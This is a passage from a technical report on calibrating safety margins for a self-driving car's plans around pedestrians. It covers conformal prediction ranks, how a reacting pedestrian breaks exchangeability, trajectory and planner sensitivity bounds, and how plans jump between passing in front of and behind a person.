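and takes the score at rank ⌈n(1 − ᾱ)⌉. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derived both versions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the formula with ᾱ, and Cherenson and Panagou use the exact rule.

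For 1,000 runs with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0387, so ᾱ is 0.0613 and the rank is 939. The table gives the ranks for other numbers of runs with the same α and δ.

| Runs | Rank for the averaged guarantee | Rank from the ᾱ formula | Exact binomial rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 27 | none | 29 |
| 150 | 136 | 150 | 142 |
| 200 | 181 | 198 | 188 |
| 500 | 451 | 478 | 462 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 939 | 916 |

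With fewer than 150 runs, ᾱ is negative and the formula gives no radius. The exact rule needs 29 runs. All n scores are below q with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, just under the permitted 0.05, so the largest of 29 scores is a valid radius. The gap grows at stricter safety levels. For α = 0.01, the formula needs 14,979 runs and the exact rule needs 299.

Even when both rules give an answer, the formula makes the plan more cautious than the engineer asked for. With 300 runs and α = δ = 0.1, the formula gives rank 289, while the exact rule gives 278. With 1,000 runs at the levels in the table, the score at rank 939 covers at least about 92.5% of new runs with 95% confidence, and with 200 runs, the score at rank 198 covers about 97%. The amount this adds to the radius depends on how far apart the highest scores are. Both rules need the same assumptions and a computer finds the exact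 rank instantly, so an engineer with a few hundred runs or fewer has little reason to use the formula.

### Choices that can spoil the guarantee

The engineer has to choose α, δ and the rank before seeing the scores. If the engineer first looks for a gap, such as the one between 0.52 and 0.71 in the list of 19 scores above, and then works out which guarantee fits it, the level depends on the data and the proof no longer applies. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, found this mistake in a published method for certifying control systems.

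They also warn against using a binary score, with 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one. The calibrated threshold is then either 0, which predicts a safe run, or 1, which allows both outcomes and is therefore uninformative. If the system fails more often than permitted, the method's guarantee holds only because the threshold is 1 often enough. The method does not estimate the failure rate. For that, Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary binomial confidence intervals, the kind of bound used to certify the tomato plans.

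Such an interval would be the natural choice for checking only whether the current plan is safe. To change the plan, a planner needs a distance, which it can put into the path constraint and enlarge to allow for a different reaction. It cannot do either with a count of unsafe runs.

A guarantee for a particular calibration set is still an average over pedestrians. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the tube could contain the paths of 95% of adults and only 45% of children, and overall coverage would still be 90%. Engineers can calibrate a separate radius for each group, a method that Vovk describes, if the planner can tell which group a person belongs to and there are enough runs for each group. But Gibbs and colleagues note that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every possible input from a finite amount of data without assumptions about how the data arise.

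### The price of the trial runs

A 90% guarantee permits about 100 unsafe runs in 1,000. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car for at least 20 episodes of 1,000 runs each, so the same guarantee permits about 2,000 unsafe runs in total. The real number may be lower, and an unsafe run is not necessarily a collision, but nobody could collect such data on a public street.

Fewer runs expose fewer people but give a larger radius. With 29 runs at the same safety level, engineers would expect at most about three to be unsafe. They have to use the largest score, which on average covers 29/30 (97%) of new runs. With 1,000 runs, they can ignore the 84 highest scores under the exact rule.

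A test track allows trials with real people if the vehicle is slow enough, as in Soni and Fox's experiment at 0.2 metres per second. However, their 540 crossings came from only 27 volunteers, and 20 crossings by one person are not independent, especially if the person is learning how the vehicle behaves. Counting one score per volunteer would leave 27 scores, two fewer than the minimum in the table. A radius measured at or below walking pace applies only to a car that drives at that pace. Engineers can safely run full-speed trials with dummies, but these trials leave out the way people step aside for a vehicle.

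Most of the work therefore uses simulators. Lindemann and colleagues calibrated with 2,000 simulated runs in their test with three pedestrians. They used 1,500 runs in the driving simulator CARLA, where a car had to cross an intersection with four pedestrians. Simulated data can also take a long time to collect. CARLA produced the data in real time, so the 2,600 runs of 30 seconds for training, calibration and testing took almost 22 hours. Because the number of runs was limited, they calibrated the radii for 30 time steps, although the drive had 60.

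A simulator moves the danger to people out of the trials, but any error in the simulated pedestrians goes straight into the radius. How much this matters depends on what engineers know about the error:

- If a real pedestrian would never be more than e metres from her simulated counterpart at any step, her score is at most e higher, by the triangle inequality. Adding e to the radius restores the guarantee. A radius of 0.5 metres with a simulator error of 0.2 metres becomes 0.7.
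- If the simulated and real probabilities of any event differ by at most η, real coverage is at least 1 − α − η. With η = 0.05, a simulated 90% could be 85% on the street. To be sure of 90%, engineers would have to calibrate for 95% in the simulator.

Lindemann and colleagues also mention robust conformal prediction, a more general version of the second correction that gives a radius valid for every distribution within a chosen distance of the simulated one. All these corrections need a value for the simulator's error, and running more simulations or testing in the same simulator won't reveal it. In CARLA, the car violated the safety constraint in only one of 100 test runs, but those runs came from the same simulated crowd as the calibration data.

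### How one reacting agent breaks exchangeability

In the earlier example of the timid car, all 1,000 calibration scores are at most 0.5 metres, ignoring the random wobble. The radius is therefore also at most 0.5 metres, whichever rank the engineer chooses. Under the revised plan, the score is at least 0.6 metres.

The proof requires the new plan's score to be equally likely to take any place among the 1,001 scores, as it would be if the runs were exchangeable. Here the new score is always the largest, so coverage drops from at least 90% to zero. Choosing a higher rank would not help, because the other 1,000 scores are all too low.

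The collapse was almost as complete in the simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, which includes the wobble. One planner took its radius from runs in which the car had no influence on the pedestrian, and never updated that radius. Its tube contained almost none of the paths the pedestrian then took.

One person is enough to cause this, even in a crowd. Lindemann and colleagues suggest using the largest error across all the people in a scene as the score. If four of five pedestrians ignore the car and the fifth jumps aside, the error for the fifth becomes the score. Lindemann and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the robot's actions do not change how people move, which they argue is approximately true for a cautious self-driving car. The assumption is least accurate when engineers revise a plan to make it less cautious.

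Even the first use of a radius can break exchangeability. Binny and Dixit consider a robot that collects its calibration data with a planner that has no margin for prediction errors, so adding the measured radius as a margin changes the policy.

The pedestrian's reaction to a plan does not by itself break exchangeability. Within one episode, she reacts to the same plan in every run, so the scores include the effect of her reaction and the radius is valid for that plan. To use the radius for a new plan, the planner has to enlarge it by the greatest distance that the change could shift her path.

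## Bounding how far a new plan moves the trajectories

The *trajectory sensitivity* β_T limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift for a given change in the plan. If no action in a T-step plan changes by more than Δu, no point on her path moves by more than β_T × Δu. With β_T = 2, for example, changing the velocity commands by up to 0.1 metres per second could move her by at most 0.2 metres. A radius of 0.5 metres measured under the old plan would then have to increase to 0.7 metres for the new one.

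### The same run under two plans

The bound compares two versions of a single run that have the same starting positions and the same noise ν at every step, and differ only in the action list. The pedestrian therefore has the same intentions and the same random wobble in both. Comparing separate runs of the old and new plans would mix the effect of the revision with chance, because a pedestrian's path varies from run to run even when the plan stays the same. Cherenson and Panagou make the same kind of comparison for robot teams. They fix everything random about a mission, including which robots take part, where they start and all the noise, and compare how it would unfold under two sets of safety margins.

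The proof compares each run of the old plan with a hypothetical run of the new plan under the same noise. Nobody can rerun a real person with identical intentions, but the argument doesn't require an actual rerun. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give this argument for feedback controllers, and it works the same way here. If the old score was at most r, the hypothetical score is at most r + β_T × Δu, so the larger radius covers the hypothetical runs at least as often as r covered the old ones. Real runs of the new plan have fresh noise from the same distribution, so their scores have the same distribution as the hypothetical ones. This last step fails if the new plan changes who turns up, for instance if a faster delivery robot attracts children who want to race it.

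The bound must also hold for every plan the planner might choose, because the planner chooses after seeing the trial runs. Cherenson and Panagou include this condition in their definition by requiring one coefficient to work for all candidate margins at once.

### Deriving the bound

The derivation depends on how strongly each equation responds to its inputs. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if changing its input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use five such constants. L_Xx limits how much the car's next state depends on its current state, and L_Xu limits how much it depends on the car's action. L_Yy, L_Yx and L_Yu limit how much the pedestrian's next state depends on her current state, the car's state and the car's action.

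Let Δx(t) be the distance between the car's states at step t in the two versions, and Δy(t) the same for the pedestrian. Both are zero at the start.

1. In one step, the car's difference can grow to at most Δx(t+1) ≤ L_Xx·Δx(t) + L_Xu·Δu.
2. Applying this repeatedly gives Δx(1) ≤ L_Xu·Δu, then Δx(2) ≤ L_Xu·(1 + L_Xx)·Δu, then Δx(3) ≤ L_Xu·(1 + L_Xx + L_Xx²)·Δu.
3. Over the whole run, Δx(t) ≤ A_T·Δu, where

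   A_T = L_Xu·(1 + L_Xx + L_Xx² + … + L_Xx^(T−1))

4. The pedestrian's difference obeys Δy(t+1) ≤ L_Yy·Δy(t) + L_Yx·Δx(t) + L_Yu·Δu. The noise adds nothing, because it is the same in both versions.
5. Replacing Δx(t) by its largest possible value gives Δy(t+1) ≤ L_Yy·Δy(t) + (L_Yx·A_T + L_Yu)·Δu.
6. This has the same form as step 1, so applying it repeatedly gives Δy(t) ≤ β_T·Δu, where

   β_T = (L_Yx·A_T + L_Yu)·(1 + L_Yy + L_Yy² + … + L_Yy^(T−1))

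The forecast stays fixed, so if each point on her path moves by at most β_T·Δu, the score can rise by at most the same amount.

Open-loop plans make this derivation simpler because the difference between two action lists is known before the run. Under a feedback policy, the actions also differ because the states differ. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle this by replacing L_x, the constant for the state, with L_x + L_u·L_π, where L_u is the constant for the action and L_π limits how strongly the policy reacts to the state. These constants have no sign, so the formula counts every correction as an increase in the difference. Take the system x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t) with the feedback u(t) = −0.6·x(t). A difference between two runs shrinks by half at each step, but the formula uses a growth factor of 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7. If the new policy adds a fixed amount to every action, the state moves by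 at most twice that amount, while the formula's bound after ten steps is 287 times that amount. Engineers can avoid this overestimate by calculating a single constant for the system and its controller together.

### What the formula gives for the car and the pedestrian

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues publish the equations of their car simulation but no value for β_T, so the figures below are this report's own, calculated by putting those equations into the formula.

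The car's position changes at each step by 0.1 seconds times the velocity command, so L_Xx = 1 and L_Xu = 0.1. Over 50 steps, this gives A_T = 5. This value is exact, because a car that drives 1 metre per second faster for five seconds ends up 5 metres further ahead.

The pedestrian responds to the car's position, not its command, so L_Yu = 0. At distance d, the car pushes her away at 1/(d² + 1) metres per second. If the car moves along the line between them, the speed of the push changes by 2d/(d² + 1)² per metre. If it moves sideways, the push changes direction, which changes her velocity by 1/(d(d² + 1)) per metre. At 0.8 metres, the smallest permitted distance, these rates are 0.59 and 0.76. Multiplying the larger one by the step length gives L_Yx = 0.076.

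L_Yy is 1.076. The 1 is there because she keeps any displacement she already has. The 0.076 is there because two versions of her standing slightly apart beside the car receive pushes in slightly different directions and so drift further apart. The result is

β_T = 0.076 × 5 × (1 + 1.076 + 1.076² + … + 1.076⁴⁹) ≈ 190

This bound is far too large to be useful. If every command changes by 0.01 metres per second, the car is never more than 5 centimetres from its old path, yet the bound allows the pedestrian to be 1.9 metres from hers. The push never exceeds 1 metre per second, so in five seconds it can move her at most 5 metres under either plan, and her two paths can't be more than 10 metres apart. Once any command changes by more than 10/190, or about 0.05 metres per second, the formula gives a weaker bound than 10 metres. At distances of 0.8 metres or more, the push is at most 0.61 metres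 per second, which lowers this threshold to about 0.03. Commands in the simulation can be as large as 5 metres per second in each direction, so a new plan can change them by far more than this.

Part of the excess comes from step 5 of the derivation, which treats the car as already 5 metres from its old path at the start of the run. Letting this gap grow by 0.1 metres per step, as it really does, lowers the bound from 190 to about 45. The rest comes mainly from assuming the steepest reaction at every step, which would require the pedestrian to stay 0.8 metres from a car that is constantly pushing her away.

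The closest distance between the two makes an enormous difference:

| Closest distance in either version | L_Yx | L_Yy | β_T over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.216 | 1.216 | about 86,000 |
| 0.8 m | 0.076 | 1.076 | about 190 |
| 2 m | 0.016 | 1.010 | 5.2 |
| 3 m | 0.006 | 1.003 | 1.6 |

Shortening the horizon from 25 steps to ten also helps, reducing β_T from 13 to 1.1 at 0.8 metres. The bound therefore works best for short plans that pass at a greater distance, but engineers usually revise a plan to pass closer.

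### Systems that forget differences

The sum in β_T grows so large because L_Yy is above 1, which makes old differences grow. If L_Yy is below 1, old differences shrink, and the sum cannot exceed 1/(1 − L_Yy), however long the run. With L_Yy = 0.9 and everything else unchanged, β_T over 50 steps falls from 190 to about 3.8.

For this to happen, the pedestrian would have to return to her intended line after the car pushed her off it. Suppose she steers back at k metres per second for every metre she is off the line. This lowers L_Yy by 0.1k, so differences stop growing once k exceeds 0.76, and L_Yy reaches 0.9 at k = 1.76. With k = 1.76, she would move back at about half a metre per second when 30 centimetres off her line, which a person could manage, but she would have to run when 2 metres off.

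A system is *contracting* if any two of its trajectories that receive the same inputs get closer by at least a fixed factor ρ < 1 at every step. Contraction leads to a related property called *incremental input-to-state stability*, which also covers trajectories with different inputs. In its simplest form, it requires

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ c·ρ^t·‖x(0) − x′(0)‖ + γ·(largest difference between the inputs so far)

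for any two trajectories x and x′, with fixed numbers c and γ. The first term says that the system forgets where it started. In a same-noise comparison both versions start in the same place, so this term is zero, and γ plays the role of β_T without growing with the horizon.

*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) applies this to robots that learn by copying an expert controller. It assumes that the system contracts under the expert and treats the difference between the learner's and the expert's actions as a change of input. This bounds the largest gap between their paths from the same start.

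In the car simulation, even if contraction kept the pedestrian's part of the bound from growing, A_T would still grow by 0.1 with every step, because the effect of a change in the car's velocity never dies out. However, the car's equation is known, so the planner can compute both car paths exactly before the run and replace A_T·Δu with the largest distance between them. With L_Yy = 0.9, moving the car's path by 1 metre would then move the pedestrian by at most 0.76 metres. This version of the bound is tighter for a revision that speeds up briefly and then slows down again, which might change some commands considerably but hardly move the car's path.

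### Six drones lifting a payload

Cherenson and Panagou gave a full derivation of this kind for six simulated drones sharing a load, three built for light lifting and three for heavy lifting. The drones must supply a total force of about 21 newtons for ten seconds. Every tenth of a second, they exchange five rounds of messages with their neighbours to decide how to divide the load. The force each drone produces differs from the force it commands, and the score is the largest such error during the mission. Each type of drone has a safety margin for this error, and a larger margin shifts load away from that type. Changing the margins therefore changes the forces, which in turn changes the errors that the margins are supposed to cover.

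The derivation compares the same mission under two sets of margins. It first bounds how much the difference in margins can change each drone's commanded force over the five rounds of messages. It then bounds how far that change in force can move each drone, which responds like a weight on a damped spring.

For such a weight, contraction depends on how one measures distance. If someone pulls it to one side and lets go, its position error shrinks while its speed rises, so simply combining the two can give a number that grows at first. Cherenson and Panagou use a weighted combination of position and velocity that shrinks by a fixed factor at every time step when no new force acts. In these weighted units, the difference d between the two versions of the mission obeys

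d(k+1) ≤ A·d(k) + b·Δr

where d lists one difference per drone, Δr is the size of the change in the margins, and A and b hold fixed coefficients. A combines the fading of old differences with the new ones that they cause through the forces. This is the pedestrian's recursion again, with a table of numbers in place of L_Yy.

The last step converts differences in force and position into a difference in the score. This requires limits on the unknown part of the error, but not a probability distribution. A heavy-lift drone's error, for instance, may include up to 25% of its own force and up to 8% of its neighbours' average force. There is also a random disturbance, but it is the same in both versions and cancels out.

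The resulting coefficients are 0.106 for the light-lift drones and 0.324 for the heavy-lift drones. Each is the most the score could rise, in newtons, if engineers changed either margin by 1 newton and left the other alone. The coefficients measure the effect of changing the margins, not the actions, so they already include the controller's response. For the car, the planner sensitivity covers that response separately.

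Cherenson and Panagou also simulated pairs of missions with identical randomness and different margins, and the difference between the trajectories stayed below the bound in every pair. The simulated drones followed the equations used in the derivation, so this confirms the algebra and the code but can't show whether real drones follow those equations. The other two tasks use mixed teams of ground vehicles and drones, and the paper states their coefficients without deriving them. The coefficients are 9.4 for the ground vehicles and 10.3 for the drones when moving in formation around obstacles, and 1.6 and 11.6 when tracking a target.

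### Formula, derivative or measured slopes

The worst-case formula gives the strongest guarantee, because its bound holds in every run and for every pair of plans if the five constants are correct. But the constants describe how people react, which the planner doesn't know. The bound also grows roughly like (1 + cL)^T, where L is the largest of the constants and c is a fixed number. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues concede that the bound can be too conservative even for moderate horizons.

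A *linearised derivative* measures how much a particular run would change if the plan changed very slightly. The engineer replays the run through a model and computes at each step how the next state changes with the current state and action, as the algorithm by Eberhard and colleagues does when improving an action list. Multiplying these derivatives along the run gives the effect of each action on each later position. For a run in which the car stays 3 metres from the pedestrian, always on the same side, the result is about 0.67 metres for each metre per second of change in the plan. The worst-case formula gives 1.6 for the same distance.

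The derivative is more accurate than the formula near that run but provides no guarantee away from it. It doesn't describe a car at 0.8 metres, where the pedestrian's reaction is almost 13 times as steep. To turn the derivative into a bound, the engineer would have to find its largest value over all plans on the straight line between the old plan and the new one, and over all possible realizations of the noise. This is again a worst-case calculation, but it covers a smaller set of plans and also requires a model of the pedestrian's reactions.

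Estimating β_T from sampled slopes doesn't require such a model. The engineer runs several plans, divides the distance between the resulting paths by the distance between the plans, and takes the largest ratio. *Lazily Adapted Constant Kinky Inference for Nonparametric Regression and Model-Reference Adaptive Control* (2017) extends Strongin's classical estimator of this type to noisy data with several inputs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest taking the slopes over a grid of radii, using the plan that the planner would choose for each radius. Slopes per metre of radius combine the pedestrian's sensitivity with the planner's, so to get β_T alone, the engineer has to divide the change in the path by the change in the action list rather than by the change in radius.

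The grid of radii keeps the number of samples manageable. According to *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), if n points are drawn at random from a space with m dimensions, the probability that no pair of them has a slope within a tolerance τ of the true constant is at most

3·exp(−c·n·τ^(2m−1))

where c depends on the number of dimensions. With τ = 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies the necessary number of samples by about 100, apart from the change in c. A radius is a single number, but a list of 50 two-dimensional velocities has 100 dimensions, so nobody could sample the space of all plans densely enough.

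Noise can also make the slope look steeper than it is. In the car simulation, the random wobble alone leaves two independent runs of the same plan about 0.2 metres apart after five seconds. If the engineer compared one run each of two plans that differ by 0.01 metres per second, the apparent slope would be around 20 even if the pedestrian ignored the car. In a simulator, the engineer can avoid this by using the same random numbers for both plans, but with real people the engineer has to allow for the noise. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) shows how to do this when the noise has a known limit.

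The main weakness of estimating a Lipschitz constant from sampled slopes is that the largest sampled slope is normally lower than the true constant, because the steepest place may lie between samples. A safety argument needs an upper bound on the constant, but *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) states that data can provide only a lower confidence bound unless every possible input has been sampled.

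Other results look more favourable, but they rely on further assumptions or give weaker guarantees. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) rounds its estimate of the steepest slope up to the next value on a preset scale, which gives a valid bound once there are enough random samples. The number needed depends on how rare the steep places are, which the engineer doesn't know. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* requires (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) samples for a bound that, with confidence 1 − δ, fails for at most a fraction ε of randomly drawn pairs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 300 samples. The bound may fail more often for the planner's next plan, because the planner chooses a route to minimise its objective, and such routes tend to pass close to the pedestrian, where the slopes are steepest.

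*On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) works out how many samples any method needs to estimate a Lipschitz constant, and proposes a least-squares estimator with finite-sample guarantees. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues rely on this work to treat sampled slopes as upper bounds that hold with confidence 1 − δ_β under mild assumptions about the density of the data.

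If those assumptions hold, estimating the slope reduces confidence in the final guarantee only slightly. The calibration fails with a probability of at most δ, and the slope estimate is too low with a probability of at most δ_β, so the confidence drops from 1 − δ to 1 − δ − δ_β. If both are 0.05, it drops from 95% to 90%. An engineer who wants to keep 95% can set both to 0.025. With 1,000 trial runs and the ᾱ formula, this raises the rank of the calibration score only from 939 to 943. The loss of confidence is therefore a minor concern compared with the assumption that no steep reaction lies between the samples.

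### Reactions that sharpen or jump

The pedestrian in the car simulation reacts more sharply as the car gets closer. When the car moves sideways, the direction of the push turns at a rate of about 0.76 per metre when the car is 0.8 metres away, 10 at 10 centimetres and 100 at 1 centimetre. At zero distance, the push has no defined direction, and it flips if the car moves from one side of her to the other. The equations therefore have no finite Lipschitz constant unless something keeps the car and the pedestrian apart. In their work on feedback controllers, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle such cases by requiring the constants only on a limited region that contains every trajectory.

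For the car, that region would be all distances of at least 0.8 metres, which looks circular because keeping this distance is what the planner is trying to guarantee. A step-by-step argument avoids the circle:

1. Take a run in which the pedestrian stayed within the measured radius under the old plan. If the old plan allowed for at least that radius, the car was never closer than 0.8 metres.
2. Suppose that the same run under the new plan has also kept this distance up to step t. The constants have then been valid so far, so at step t+1 she is still inside the enlarged tube.
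3. The new plan keeps the car at least 0.8 metres from every point in that tube, so the distance also holds at step t+1. The argument then repeats until the end of the run.

This protection does not cover runs in which she left the measured radius under the old plan, but the chance constraint already counts those runs as possible failures.

Jumps at a safe distance are harder to deal with. Suppose a car comes straight towards someone who steps half a metre to the left if it is slightly to her right, and half a metre to the right if it is slightly to her left. Moving the car's path by 1 centimetre, or even 1 millimetre, can then move her by 1 metre. The ratio of her movement to the change in the car's path has no upper limit, so β_T doesn't exist.

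Decisions about who goes first have the same effect. The walkers in Soni and Fox's experiment either gave way to the vehicle or didn't. If a car arriving a fraction of a second earlier makes someone wait instead of walking on at 0.5 metres per second, after five seconds she is 2.5 metres from where she would have been. Sampled slopes can easily miss this. If all the sampled plans lead to the same decision, the measured slope is small and looks reliable.

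A weaker guarantee may still hold, because a small revision changes the decision only for people who were close to deciding differently. If the decision changes in 2% of runs and the bound holds in the others, coverage falls from 90% to no lower than 88%, and calibrating for 92% would restore it. The engineer then needs an upper limit on how often a revision could change the decision, which trial runs of the old plan alone can't provide.

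## Bounding how far the planner moves when its margin changes

The trajectory sensitivity β_T converts a change of plan into a shift in the pedestrian's path, but engineers need to know that shift before the new plan exists. The planner needs a radius to compute a plan, and the right radius depends on how much the plan will change. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore use a second number, the *planner sensitivity* L_U. If the radius changes from r to r′, no action in the optimal plan changes by more than L_U × |r − r′|. For example, if L_U = 0.2, reducing the radius by half a metre changes each velocity command by at most 0.1 metres per second.

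L_U is easier to find than β_T in one respect, because it describes the engineers' own software rather than how people react. The engineers can run the planner for as many radii as they like, with no pedestrian and no noise. But a tiny change in the radius sometimes produces a completely different route, and then no finite L_U exists.

### Differentiating the optimal plan

Let π stand for the whole action list, stacked into one column. The planner minimises the cost J(π) subject to constraints of the form

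a_k(π) + b_k·r ≤ 0

The car has one such constraint for each time step. Here a_k is the required gap minus the distance from the car to the pedestrian's predicted position, and b_k is 1. A constraint is *active* if the plan only just satisfies it, meaning its left-hand side is zero.

At an optimal plan, no small permitted change lowers the cost. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this with a number λ_k for each constraint, called its multiplier. The multiplier works like a price, because it gives the rate at which the cost would fall if someone loosened the constraint. The conditions are:

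- The plan satisfies every constraint.
- No multiplier is negative, and the multiplier of every inactive constraint is zero, since loosening a constraint that is not in the way saves nothing.
- ∇J + Σ λ_k·∇a_k = 0, where ∇ lists the derivatives with respect to each action. Any small change that would lower the cost therefore breaks an active constraint.

Now suppose that the radius grows slightly and the same constraints stay active. The last condition must still hold, and the active constraints must still equal zero. Differentiating both with respect to r gives

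H·dπ/dr + Gᵀ·dλ/dr = 0

G·dπ/dr + b = 0

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of J + Σ λ_k·a_k, no longer the safety function. It measures how sharply the cost and the active constraints curve. G has one row for each active constraint, containing the derivatives of a_k with respect to every action, and Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns exchanged. The column vectors b and λ contain the b_k and λ_k of the active constraints.

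The first equation gives dπ/dr = −H⁻¹Gᵀ·dλ/dr. Inserting this into the second gives dλ/dr = (G H⁻¹Gᵀ)⁻¹b, and therefore

dπ/dr = −H⁻¹Gᵀ(G H⁻¹Gᵀ)⁻¹b

This is the smallest, as measured by H, of all the small changes that keep the active constraints at zero. L_U is the largest change in any action per metre of radius that the formula gives over the permitted range of radii.

The matrix H has to be exact. Many solvers approximate it because this is faster and still leads to the right plan. But when Frey, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2025) used a common approximation on a 50-step control problem in *Differentiable Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, the resulting derivatives were completely wrong.

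### Stopping short of a line

A car has a target speed of 1 metre per second. Holding that speed for the full run of 50 steps, each 0.1 seconds long, would take it exactly to a line 5 metres ahead, but it must end the run at least r metres short of the line. The cost is half the sum of the squared differences between each speed command and the target speed.

1. The second derivatives of this cost are 1 for each command and 0 for each pair of different commands, so H is the identity matrix and drops out.
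2. Each command moves the final position by 0.1 metres per metre per second, so G is a row of fifty entries of 0.1, and b = 1.
3. G·Gᵀ = 50 × 0.1² = 0.5.
4. Each entry of dπ/dr is −0.1/0.5 = −0.2.

Each command falls by 0.2 metres per second per metre of radius, so L_U = 0.2. A direct check confirms this, since raising r from 0.5 to 1 metre reduces the distance the car covers from 4.5 to 4 metres and its speed from 0.9 to 0.8 metres per second.

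In this example, the sensitivity L_U is one divided by the time available. If the car had to be r metres short of a line after ten steps, L_U would be 1. Shortening the horizon can therefore make the planner more sensitive, even though it greatly reduced β_T in the pedestrian example.

The plan moves much more when constraints nearly conflict. Suppose the car must also clear a railway crossing 4.45 metres from the start by step 49. With r = 0.5, both constraints are active, and the last command has to be 0.5 metres per second. If r grows by 1 centimetre, the car still has to travel 4.45 metres by step 49, so only the last command can change. It drops to 0.4 metres per second, so L_U rises from 0.2 to 10.

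### Conditions for a finite bound

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that L_U is finite if, for every radius in the range, the planning problem meets the following conditions:

- It is feasible, meaning that at least one plan satisfies the constraints.
- It is convex, which means that the average of two permitted plans is also permitted and costs no more than the average of their costs.
- It has a single best plan, and the cost rises in every direction that the active constraints leave open.
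- No active constraint merely repeats others, and every active constraint has a positive multiplier. The set of active constraints then stays the same when the radius changes slightly.

L_U can be finite even if the active set changes. If the line were 6 metres away, it would not affect the commands until r reached 1 metre, and after that each command would fall by 0.2 per metre of r. The plan has a *kink* at r = 1, where the slope changes from 0 to −0.2, but L_U is still 0.2. According to Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros (2025), in *Differentiable-by-design Nonlinear Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, the solution has only directional derivatives at such points, one for an increase and another for a decrease. Engineers can use the steeper of the two for the bound.

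The car and pedestrian example only partly meets these conditions. Feasibility is easy to check. The car must start at least 0.8 + r metres from the pedestrian's predicted position, or 2.8 metres when the radius r is 2. The active set will usually change, because a larger forbidden disc touches the car's path at more time steps, but the resulting kinks do little harm.

The proof does not cover the car example that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use to demonstrate their method, because the set of safe plans in that example is not convex. One plan may pass the pedestrian safely on the left and another on the right, but their average goes through her predicted position. The derivative formula still works for small changes around a plan that stays on one side, but without convexity nothing ensures that the planner will stay on that side.

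### How a plan jumps from one side to the other

*Globally Guided Trajectory Planning in Dynamic Environments* (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2023) explains that each moving obstacle creates two ways of passing it, and that each is a *local optimum*, a plan that no small change can improve. Five pedestrians can therefore create up to 32 combinations. A change in the radius may alter which combination is best under the planner's objective.

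Suppose a car again prefers to drive at 1 metre per second. A pedestrian crosses its lane 2.3 metres ahead of the starting point and is in the lane from second 2 to second 3. During that second, the car must be at least 0.8 + r metres from the crossing point. It can pass in front of her by speeding up for two seconds, or behind her by slowing down for three. With the same cost as before, the two options compare as follows:

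| Radius | Cost of passing in front | Cost of passing behind | Best speed for the first two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 5.63 | 6.02 | 1.75 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 7.23 | 7.35 | 1.85 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 8.10 | 8.07 | 0.27 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 10.00 | 9.60 | 0.20 m/s |

The best plan switches at a radius of about 0.68 metres. Revisions usually shrink the radius, which corresponds to moving up the table. Trimming the margin by a few centimetres can therefore make a car that used to wait for the pedestrian cut in front of her at seven times the speed. Any change that crosses the switching radius, however small, changes the commands by about 1.6 metres per second. Even with a trajectory sensitivity of only 1.6, the new tube would have to be 2.6 metres wider.

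The derivative stays at 0.5 metres per second per metre while the car passes in front and at −0.33 while it passes behind, so it does not show that a switch is near. Jin, Mou and Pappas (2021), in *Safe Pontryagin Differentiable Programming*, describe the usual conditions for differentiability as very mild and say that optimal trajectories satisfy them almost everywhere. That is good enough for tuning a controller by following derivatives. But the plan in this example is differentiable at every radius except one, and its jump there rules out any finite L_U.

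The best achievable cost doesn't reveal the jump either, because the two options have the same cost at the switch, so engineers have to compare the plans themselves. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating both sensitivities on a grid of radii, where the estimate of L_U is the steepest slope between any two plans. In this example, the slope between 0.6 and 0.7 metres is about 16. Refining the grid to steps of 1 centimetre raises the steepest slope to about 160. A slope that keeps growing as the grid gets finer indicates a jump, whereas at a kink it levels off. With only a single coarse grid, the engineers might mistake 16 for a large but valid L_U.

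A solver that searches only near its starting point can also hide a jump, because the initial guess determines which local optimum it returns (de Groot, Ferranti and colleagues, 2024, *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*). If each search starts from the previous plan, the solver may pass an obstacle on the same side throughout the test, then switch sides later when someone restarts it from a different guess.

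### Keeping the planner on one side

The most reliable remedy is to choose the side in advance and write it into the constraints. For each step t, the engineer picks a direction n(t), a vector of length 1 pointing from the pedestrian's predicted position ŷ(t) towards the chosen side, and requires

n(t)·(x(t) − ŷ(t)) ≥ d_min + r

The left-hand side measures how far the car is from her predicted position in that direction. The straight-line distance is at least as large, so the constraint is safe. The constraint replaces the outside of a disc with the convex region beyond a straight line.

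With the car simulation's equations and cost, the optimal plan is then unique whenever a plan exists. It is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the radius, so L_U is finite over any range of radii for which a plan exists. L_U depends on when the two come closest. The formula gives an L_U of 0.4 if the constraint is active only at step 25, and about 2 if it is active only at step 45, when the car has half a second left to return to its goal.

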